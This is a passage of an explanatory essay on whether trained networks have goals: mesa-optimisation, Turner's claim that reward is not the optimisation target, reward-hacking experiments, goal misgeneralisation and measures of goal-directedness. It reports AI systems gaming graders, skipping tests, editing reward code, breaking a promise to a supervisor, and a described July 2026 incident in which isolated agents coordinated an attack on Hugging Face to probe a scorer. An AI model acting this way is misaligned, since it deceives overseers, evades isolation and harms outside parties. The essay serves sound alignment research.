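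| What counts as the system | Candidates | Criterion | Internal search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network during one pass | Perhaps none; it may only copy the name next to the lowest number | None needed beyond that | Not established |
| The network and its transcript | Three routes | Travel time, stated in the text | Yes |
| The network, its transcript and a program that looks up travel times | Three routes | Travel time, measured by the program | Yes, though programmers wrote part of it |

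Hubinger and colleagues require the objective to be represented within the system, but they don't say where a system like this one ends. We could treat the transcript as the network's output, like a chess program's moves, or as working memory, like the grids that the Sokoban network carries over from one move to the next. Working memory fits better because the network both writes to the transcript and reads from it, although people can also read and edit the text.

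The better boundary depends on the question. We should include the transcript and any software when predicting what the courier's assistant will do today, because they affect the result. If the question is whether training left the network with an objective of its own, we should leave them out, because the courier supplied the aim of saving time and that aim disappears with the conversation. Only the parameters remain for the next user, for whom the same network might write out a search for the cheapest route or the most scenic one.

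### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

All this assumes that the model uses the text it writes to make its choice. If it settled on the tunnel before writing anything, the comparison would have no effect on the choice.

On problems with many steps, written steps do seem to be necessary. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (a different team from the one that studied star graphs), tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the tasks. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit occurred an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt contained the whole sequence, so the model could in principle have worked out the answer before writing, but without written steps it did little better than guessing. When it wrote out steps, the researchers could not read the answer from its activations until it had counted the last digit.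 Their probe was right about half the time before that point and over 90% of the time after it.

A probe can miss information that has an unexpected form, but the poor results without written steps support the same conclusion. The star-graph tests support it too. Models that wrote out the route solved much deeper problems than GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, could solve with its reasoning switched off. The researchers who ran these tests take this as some support for monitoring what models write, because if a model can't do a long calculation without writing it down, an overseer can read the steps.

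By contrast, on easier problems that mostly call for knowledge, the probes found a rough signal of the answer near the start of the reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its written reasoning on up to 16% of problems with almost no loss of accuracy. Maar's team also cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote reasoning that justified that answer, so in those cases the answer shaped the reasoning.

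A written explanation can also misdescribe a computation. When Lindsey's team asked Haiku for 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the sum and another computed its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation came after the answer, so it could not have produced it. Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to affect it, especially when the problem has too many steps for a single pass through the network, but it may still omit things that affected the result.

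### Long tasks

By early 2026, language models with written notes and software tools could complete long pieces of work on their own, and the lookup-table essay accepts this as a fact that any theory has to explain. For example, an agent might spend hours repairing a faulty program, repeatedly editing the code, running the tests and reading the error messages until all the tests pass.

An agent that succeeds at such a task keeps to one aim over thousands of tokens and recovers from setbacks. Together with its computer, it is an optimising system by Flint's definition, since it moves back towards working code after something goes wrong. By watching it, we can learn much about whether it can finish the job or do damage along the way.

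The same success could come from different mechanisms. The network might compare many possible repairs internally, predict what each would do and write only the best one. Or it might write the first repair that resembles something that worked in training and rely on the tests to reject bad ones. This would still be a search, but the tests would contain the criterion and the network would only supply guesses. From watching models at work, the essay's author has the impression that they usually work in this second way, trying one strategy after another without using earlier failures in much detail. To settle the question, researchers would have to find a plan inside the network and change it, as they did with the rhymes, but in a task that lasts for hours instead of a single line.

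## Does training on reward produce a network that pursues reward?

An agent that edits a faulty program until its tests pass may be aiming at working code, at passing tests, or at the reward that passing tests brought in training. Reward need not become the trained network's goal, even though textbooks on reinforcement learning describe an agent's job as maximising it. The reason lies in what reward does to a network during training.

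### One update

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly. Suppose a warehouse robot comes to a fork and can turn left or right. Its network gives each action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(left) = e^(left score) / (e^(left score) + e^(right score))

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The robot turns left, and the training program records a reward of 1. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, then changes each score by

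step size × reward × slope of ln P(left) with respect to that score

The slope is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left score and −0.5 for the right score. With a step size of 0.1, the scores move to 0.05 and −0.05, and P(left) rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.525. The table shows the effect other rewards would have had.

| Reward for turning left | Left score | Right score | New P(left) |
|---|---|---|---|
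| 2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 |

This calculation uses the reward only as a multiplier. A reward of 2 with a step size of 0.05 would produce the same scores as a reward of 1 with a step size of 0.1, so the network can't contain a record of which pair was used. The network uses camera images to choose, and the reward need not be among its inputs. If the developers stop computing rewards after training, the robot will still favour turning left.

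The training process does maximise reward here. The REINFORCE update, averaged over the actions the robot might take, moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Reward is therefore the base objective, but the finished policy could still neither represent nor pursue it.

### Turner's thesis

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner, who also objects to calling trained networks "agents", predicts that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that value their reward signal intrinsically and above other things. In his view, it is better to treat reward as something that shapes what the network computes, by making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Researchers often treat a reward function instead as a utility function, which states how good each outcome is. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay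 to model-free policy gradients, including REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used later method.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A warehouse robot would qualify if it reliably left its parcels undelivered to press a button that gave it reward. He says that such an agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. A lookup table could qualify if it listed "press the button" for every situation with a button. Conversely, a robot could search through thousands of routes for the best way to deliver a parcel and have no tendency to press the button. Whether a network is a reward optimiser is therefore a separate question from whether it is a mesa-optimiser.

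Turner's main argument is about which computations reward strengthens. Suppose a person rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the updates mostly build on that processing. If the robot could instead learn to put rubbish away because doing so leads to reward, then in a blue training room it could equally learn to do so because it leads to seeing a blue wall, which nobody expects. Once the robot can predict what the reward button does, it can also predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

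Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they require the learner to explore far more than any real system could. A robot that tried every action at least once, for example, would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, Turner says, our learning would force us to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

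He also rejects the argument that training selects for agents with high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching red objects in the maze where every door was red.

I think this last argument shows that we can't infer the network's goal from its training objective. But it doesn't support the prediction that reward will *not* become the main goal, because reward is one of the things that training selects for. That prediction depends on Turner's account of what networks learn first. He holds this account tentatively, expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward, and says he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

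### Did researchers make this mistake?

In the comments on Turner's essay, the researcher Richard Ngo says that fewer people had made this mistake than Turner thinks. One of Hubinger's co-authors says that "Risks from Learned Optimization" already made the basic point by distinguishing the base objective from whatever the trained model pursues. Turner replies that the 2019 paper still calls reward an objective, which he finds misleading, but the co-author regards this as a matter of terminology. Turner also quotes several standard texts that describe agents as maximising reward, and says that he believed this himself after a doctorate in reinforcement-learning theory.

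The quotations don't show who was confused, because a sentence such as "the agent maximises reward" can describe either the algorithm or the policy it produces. One commenter recommends always saying which one is meant.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputes the prediction itself. He argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select that policy. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a reward when a camera at the loading bay detects a parcel, and in 2 deliveries out of 100 the camera misses the parcel unless the robot turns it to face the lens. Over 100 deliveries, a robot that aims only to deliver parcels gets 98 rewards, while one that aims to get them detected gets 100. Training can act on that difference, however small, but there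 would be no difference if the camera never made mistakes.

Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, answers that early training may contain no such mistakes. By the time they appear, the robot may already be set on delivering parcels and may understand its situation well enough to avoid experiences that would change this. Christiano thinks this scenario requires reward and task to match almost perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Byrnes would weaken Turner's conclusion from "won't" to "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. That seems to me about the strongest conclusion the 2022 arguments support, because how often and how early reward and task differ varies between training runs.

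### Planners and inner learners

Some systems do use a reward function to choose their outputs. For example, a program can have a language model write 16 answers, score each with a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), and return the one with the highest score. This program literally searches for reward, even if the language model inside it doesn't. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, explicitly maximises reward, but he doesn't think real training approaches it.

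AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is a harder case. Like AlphaGo, it combines a search with a learned network that evaluates positions. Turner argues that the network may have learned to value something that correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces. The writer Gwern replies that enough search corrects such errors, because it eventually reaches the ends of games. As evidence, he notes that Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead, which fits a reward that depends on whether they win and not by how much.

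Gwern's more important objection is that a model-free method can itself train a network that tracks reward. Suppose there are two levers and only the left one gives a reward. If we use REINFORCE to train a simple network with no inputs, it learns to pull the left lever. If we then freeze its parameters and swap the levers, it keeps pulling the left one and gets no reward. But suppose we use the same method to train a recurrent network that receives the history of its own pulls and rewards as input, and we swap the levers from time to time during training. If we then freeze this network's parameters and swap the levers again, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the other.

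The second network has learned to learn from reward. Researchers call this meta-learning, and it is related to in-context regression. Reward is now one of the network's inputs, and training favours networks that use it. So a model-free training algorithm can produce a policy that responds to reward.

Gwern describes the inner procedure as a model-based one that maximises utility by updating its estimate of whether a swap has occurred. That may correctly describe some recurrent networks, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish it. As he says, a simple rule could do the job with a tiny fraction of the computation, by repeating the last choice while recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switching. Such a rule responds to reward without predicting or comparing anything. We also can't apply Turner's test to the levers, because there is no task apart from getting the reward.

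### Habit, means and end

Suppose a coding agent marks difficult tests to be skipped, and its program then passes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses a case like this to show that a model can exploit its reward through a narrow habit, without reasoning about what earns reward. The same behaviour could come from an agent that wants a high score as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from modifying it, or from one that wants the score for its own sake. The three kinds of agent would react differently to new information.

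| Why the agent skips tests | It learns that the grader now penalises skipping | It learns that scores no longer have any consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reinforced the habit | Keeps skipping | Keeps skipping |
| A high score serves another aim | Stops | Pursues the other aim directly |
| It values the score for itself | Stops | Still tries to score highly |

Real agents could be mixtures of these, and the last two rows don't specify exactly what an agent seeks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an agent might seek high reward over the current episode, strong reinforcement of each individual action, or deployment regardless of its reward. These aims usually lead to the same behaviour in training but could lead to different behaviour afterwards.

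### Reward hacking

By 2025, language models trained by reinforcement learning were often exploiting flaws in how programs scored their work, known as reward hacking. Many took this as evidence against Turner's 2022 essay. He replies in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program that should compute them. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner says nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which the essay was not about.

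The distinction is fair, since we would expect the REINFORCE update to strengthen a habit of hard-coding the expected outputs if that habit earned rewards. But the distinction also makes the thesis harder to refute. A model that wanted reward above all else would game specifications too, because that is usually the easiest way to get reward.

In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), researchers trained language models in four kinds of game, each with a loophole. The loopholes involved rules that applied only in some contexts, a measure that stood in for the real aim, a reward the model could tamper with, and assessment by the model itself. The models often learned to exploit them without being told to. This shows that training produces behaviour that earns reward, but a model could learn each exploit as a separate trick rather than pursue reward in general.

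A better test is whether learning some exploits makes a model more likely to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of these, GPT-OSS models used the others more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. The Qwen models seem to have become better at finding exploits but no more inclined to look for them, whereas the GPT-OSS models seem to have acquired a more general tendency to look for them. Such a tendency still need not be a desire for reward.

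What a model writes before it acts doesn't resolve this either. Turner lists several explanations for a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, seeking reward for some further purpose, or valuing it for itself. He finds more support in an experiment at Anthropic that gradually led a model towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

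Turner has nevertheless moved some way towards his critics, and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he used to. In 2022 he argued that a network would form its main goals before it knew anything about reward. He has withdrawn this argument for language models, because they learn a great deal about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, and training can then reinforce thoughts about it. Their training text also includes many stories in which a clever AI tries to maximise its reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce reward optimisation spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if a model chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal.

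### Changing what a model knows about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark's team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closest to testing this directly. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever automated process scores the model's work. This definition is narrower than Turner's in one respect, because it requires the model to represent the grader. But it covers both models that seek reward as a means and models that value it for its own sake.

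Such a model normally behaves just like one that does what its developers want, since graders mostly reward what developers want. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of artificial articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

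gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A model that follows only the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that follows only users would have a gap of −100. A habit of writing in style A would give a gap of zero, because both copies would have it. The researchers first tried describing only one party's preference, but the models seemed to infer that everybody else shared it. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model may recognise a test and give the answer the tester appears to want.

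To check the method, they trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap was a correct indicator of whom each model had learned to please. They also measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

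They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more often with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU law. When two of the other parties conflicted, how often the models sided with each changed comparatively little. So training hadn't simply made o3 more obedient to any party mentioned in the documents.

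In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then turned out to need it to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards completion and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants completion. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
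|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand condition is close to the choice in Turner's definition. When the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, the late version usually gave up the task, even though the leadership supposedly wanted it done. I think this is strong evidence against explaining all reward hacking by narrow habits, because a fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises would not have changed with the grader's supposed preference.

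However, this result doesn't refute Turner's prediction. The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when they said the grader rewarded completion, so the documents' main effect was to make it more honest when they said the grader rewarded honesty. It also had no opportunity to interfere with the reward signal. The researchers limit their claims to the situations they tested, and say their measure can't distinguish seeking reward as a means from valuing it for itself. The result also doesn't require an internal search, since a network could have acquired a general rule to do whatever it has learned that the grader rewards.

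Højmark's team cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which describes internal signals that distinguish environments where cheating is easier. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) found that training language models with reward and punishment in a maze drew on an existing representation of how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals. Strengthening the punishment signal during unrelated tasks led to more refusals and backtracking. Reward can therefore leave a usable trace inside a network without ever being one of its inputs. But a network that uses a signal of success doesn't necessarily have that signal as a goal.

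### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, about 1,200 agents it had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by stealing answers.

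Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It didn't, and they could have had a perfect score just by submitting the answers. They were therefore responding to a scorer they had inferred from what they had read, not one that had penalised them in this test. Agents with a simple habit of submitting whatever answer passes would have finished much sooner. The agents' behaviour fits reward-seeking as Højmark's team define it.

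It is weaker evidence that the agents valued reward for its own sake. Some of them looked for ways to interfere with the scoring, which goes beyond ordinary specification gaming. But agents given impossible tasks never had to choose between completing the task and getting the score, so we don't know which they would have preferred. An evaluation score is also different from the reward used to update a network's parameters.

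Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which would be surprising if each wanted only a high score for itself. In several cases the agent thought it had already ruined its chances and had little to lose. Another agent abandoned a risky experiment because the experiment might have made it fail its own task. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so reward may have reinforced a habit of helping others.

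Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and warn that these made mistakes and often adopted the outlook of the agents they were studying. Their investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. On that question, Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* (2026) describes an episode from OpenAI's technical report. In an earlier training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found the hidden original and copied it. The copy produced the right output, so the agent received a reward. That reward makes similar behaviour more likely, whether the network understands copying as a way to score highly or has only learned to look for hidden files.

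## Can a network have a goal without an internal search, and can the goal be measured?

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a game called Keys and Chests, in which an agent explores a maze, picks up keys and opens chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. If keys are scarce in training, a network can do well by following the wall until a key comes into view and then going to it. In a maze with more keys than chests, the same network would keep collecting keys long after it had enough. It would look like an agent that wanted keys, although it never compared one route with another.

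Barnett used this case against the 2019 definition of an optimiser, which requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. The key collector doesn't meet the definition, since the only selection it makes is at its last layer, where it picks the action with the highest score. But it competently pursues the wrong thing, which is the kind of failure the idea of a mesa-optimiser was supposed to explain.

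Barnett also argued that people don't meet the definition, although they are the standard example of a mesa-optimiser. He thinks a person usually considers at most three or four alternatives before acting, so heuristics have already ruled out most of the options. He sees little reason to believe that the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective function.

A critic objected that terrorists planning an attack search for a plan that serves their aim. Barnett accepted that a person who lists every option, scores each one and picks the best is an optimiser, but said that most human action, such as walking around or talking to people, isn't like that. The critic then suggested that the brain's objective could be encoded in the connections between its neurons. Barnett replied that an objective is explicit only if we could easily extract it, and he expects it to be very hard to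 extract a consistent one from a brain. Developers who hope to find and check a network's objective could face the same difficulty, because the network may not have one.

Barnett preferred the term "malign generalisation", which means that a system trained for one purpose does something else in use, with results so bad that we would rather it had failed completely. When the critic asked for a realistic example without a mesa-optimiser, Barnett conceded that he hadn't argued this point adequately. He argued that people are dangerous, so if they aren't mesa-optimisers, a dangerous system need not be one either. That argument depends on his strict reading of "explicit". I think the key collector is a better argument because it doesn't depend on any claim about brains, though collecting too many keys isn't very dangerous.

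Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors on the 2019 paper, replied that the paper had conflated two claims. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but he kept the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion that selected the system. The key collector's goal differs in this way whether or not it runs an internal search, since training selected it for opening chests and it goes after keys.

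Mikulik wanted to keep talking about goals, even though the phrase "malign generalisation" would make it possible to avoid them. If a system competently pursues a goal unrelated to its reward, we can see why the outcome might be arbitrarily bad by the standard of that reward. He admitted that nobody had a good model of goals yet, but thought that any reasonable model would let us distinguish a system's goal from the criterion used to select the system.

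### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a version of Barnett's game and three other tests. They trained feedforward networks on program-generated levels, then changed one feature of the levels.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Generally ignored the coin and went to the end |
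| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The key-collecting agent sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

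Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent gets little reward in a new environment because it appears to optimise something else, though it still acts capably. If the agent gets stuck or dies instead, its capabilities have failed to generalise. The definition concerns only the behavioural objective. They say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. These networks might search internally, but the results don't depend on it.

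An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, so we have to compare its results with a baseline. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

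It is harder to say what the agent was pursuing instead, because "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit its behaviour in ordinary levels. Langosco's team therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so "move right" was the better description.

The training method, PPO, also trains a critic, which predicts future reward and helps adjust the part that chooses actions. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was at the wall, and they were about the same with or without a coin. So the critic had learned to assign a high value to reaching the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. The critic is the closest thing to an explicit objective in a system of this kind, but the agent didn't pursue what the critic rated highly.

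Training on more varied levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, even when just 2% of the levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training.

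*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the problem. Suppose two objectives recommend the same behaviour in every training situation, but in some new situation whatever is best for one is very bad for the other. If we know only that a training process produces a capable agent that does as well as possible in training, we can't rule out that the agent will pursue the wrong objective in the new situation. The proof shows only that such an agent exists. Which agent we get depends on what the training process tends to learn first, which is an empirical question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether we can predict which objective an agent will pursue from how it was trained, using over 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

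The moved coin is still a standard illustration of how AI systems can acquire unintended goals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it this way. Some researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" more loosely than Langosco's team did. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it to a decision-tree policy that learned to reach a fixed corner without touching lava. The policy got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. By the 2021 definition, that looks more like a failure of capability, because the policy didn't move competently towards any location.

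### What kind of thing is a goal?

Saying that the key collector "has the goal of collecting keys" could mean at least three things. The most permissive reading is Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has whatever goals help us predict its behaviour. The key collector has the goal in this sense, but that tells us nothing about its mechanism. A system may also have several such goals at once. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit the agent's behaviour until someone made the wall permeable.

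On a stricter reading, a goal is an internal representation that controls what the system does. Abel and Ho (2026) develop this view in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, drawing on work in psychology and computer science. On their account, goals control rational behaviour, so a person who has the goal of running the Boston marathon will tend to do what makes that likely, such as training. Goals also combine with each other and with new knowledge. If the runner also wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it, the runner will start to stretch.

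A habit doesn't combine with new knowledge in this way, and psychologists use this difference to test animals. They might train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal. The CoinRun agent kept going to the old place, so no representation of the coin controlled its behaviour. But the result doesn't show whether the agent represented moving right as a goal or moved right only out of habit.

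Abel and Ho give another example that distinguishes goals from habits. A rat can reach a big piece of cheese by passing a small blue piece on one side or a small pink piece on the other. If both small pieces are available and the rat averages its two usual routes, it may walk straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. A rat that combines the two goals before deciding how to move will collect all three pieces. We could test a network the same way by training it on two tasks separately and then giving it both at once.

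On the third reading, a goal is a convenient name for a set of learned dispositions, a view sometimes called goal reductionism, as opposed to goal realism. The key collector follows walls, approaches keys it can see and opens chests when it reaches them. On this view, "it wants keys" summarises these tendencies and doesn't refer to anything else in the network. The dispositions can favour different outcomes in different situations. Mini and co-authors found that a maze-solving network pursued several goals depending on the context, which fits this view better than the idea that a network stores a single goal.

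None of the three readings requires an internal search. A warehouse robot could meet even the stricter one by storing the coordinates of the loading bay and steering towards them with a formula. If we changed the stored coordinates, it would drive somewhere else.

| What a goal is | Key collector | Robot with stored coordinates | How we could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful way to predict a system | Wants keys | Wants to reach the bay | Compare predictions with behaviour |
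| A representation that controls behaviour | No goal, unless something inside it represents keys as a target | Wants to reach the bay | Change the representation and see whether behaviour follows |
| A bundle of dispositions | Several tendencies that usually lead to keys | A tendency to steer towards a stored place | Find situations in which the tendencies conflict |

The robot's goal is less flexible than the marathon runner's. If a shelf blocks its path, the formula may drive it into the shelf, whereas a robot that searches could find a way round. So search isn't necessary for having a goal in the stricter sense, but it is one way to combine a goal with new information, which affects what the robot can do to achieve it.

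Abel and Ho borrow two terms from linguistics to describe what different representations of a goal have in common. They call a goal's form its syntax and the behaviour it favours its semantics. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan from because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of every restaurant to avoid. Two networks could likewise have goals that mean the same thing but take very different forms.

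The form also limits which goals we can express. Abel and Ho discuss a theorem that some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones don't correspond to any reward that depends only on the latest experience. Suppose a robot goes through two doorways in turn and should keep to the same side in both, left or right, and we give each choice at each doorway its own reward. Left-left has to earn more than right-left, so left must earn more than right at the first doorway. But right-right has to earn more than left-right, so right must earn more than left there. No set of rewards meets both conditions, even though the instruction is easy to state in words.

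This matters when inferring a goal by fitting rewards to behaviour. If the robot tosses a coin before each trip to choose left or right, then keeps to that side throughout, it will go left at each doorway half the time across many trips. An observer who considers only rewards for single doorways would conclude that it had no goal.

### Scoring a mouse

Before we can decide whether an agent has misgeneralised, we have to know whether it is pursuing anything. Langosco's team proposed comparing two explanations of its path, either that it is an agent trying to reach some target or that it is a device following a fixed policy. In their test on a small grid, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorised a single path and got stuck had a probability of 0.07. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in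 larger environments.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this choice between two explanations with a score. They start from the intentional stance, so a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a goal helps us to predict its decisions. The score for a policy π and a known goal is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what precedes D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

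MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. D is a decision, |D| is the number of options, and the sum runs over all decisions. E is the average over what happens when the system follows its real policy π. The first logarithm measures how well a model policy π′ predicts the decision, and the second measures how well random guessing would. Each π′ models how a system with this goal might behave at some level of skill. It achieves that level but is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids further assumptions about the system.

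In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese side 90% of the time. Each model policy then goes to the cheese with some probability q, and with logarithms to base 2 its score is

0.9 × log₂(q) + 0.1 × log₂(1 − q) + 1

The final 1 comes from subtracting log₂(1/2).

| Model policy: chance of going to the cheese, q | Score in bits |
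|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.32 |

The best model has q = 0.9, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.53 bits. A mouse that always chose the cheese side would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that chose at random would score 0, and one that chose the cheese side 80% of the time would score 0.28.

A mouse that went *away* from the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.53, because the score measures how much the goal helps to predict what the mouse does, whether it seeks or avoids the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. They also prove that the score doesn't change if we count the cheese as twice as valuable, and that it is zero for anything the system can't influence.

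If we don't know the goal, we can score every goal in a class and keep the highest score. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid had to reach a target region near a cliff. As the region grew, the agent's score for that official goal fell, because a larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to. But the highest score across all goals stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, and the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its path well.

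The score depends only on behaviour, so a lookup table would get the same score as a planner that made the same choices. This fits Mikulik's wish to keep the concept of a goal without committing to optimisers. But a high score can mean very little. If goals can be about the system's own actions, every policy that never chooses at random gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

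The score also can't detect goal misgeneralisation from training behaviour alone. In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end require the same moves, so both goals predict the agent's behaviour equally well. The scores differ only after someone moves the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals are those that still predict its behaviour after such changes, but they leave this to later work.

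### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of their objections concern unusual cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every mouse scores 0, including one that would run to cheese if there were any. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, trying to reach the hole looks the same as wandering. These cases don't seem to me to weaken the measure much, because MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures evidence of a goal and that a low score doesn't prove there is none, and we can test the mouse in another maze.

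Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. We can separate some of these possibilities by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for another kind, but each result leaves finer distinctions open. The test with the permeable wall showed whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall, but not whether it would still move right in a level where the whole scene had changed.

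The measure also treats the mouse as the only decision-maker. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that want the same cheese and move at the same time. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the diagrams MacDermott's team uses don't allow such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Without a theory of how the mice reason about each other, an observer also can't tell whether a mouse that walks away from the cheese is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

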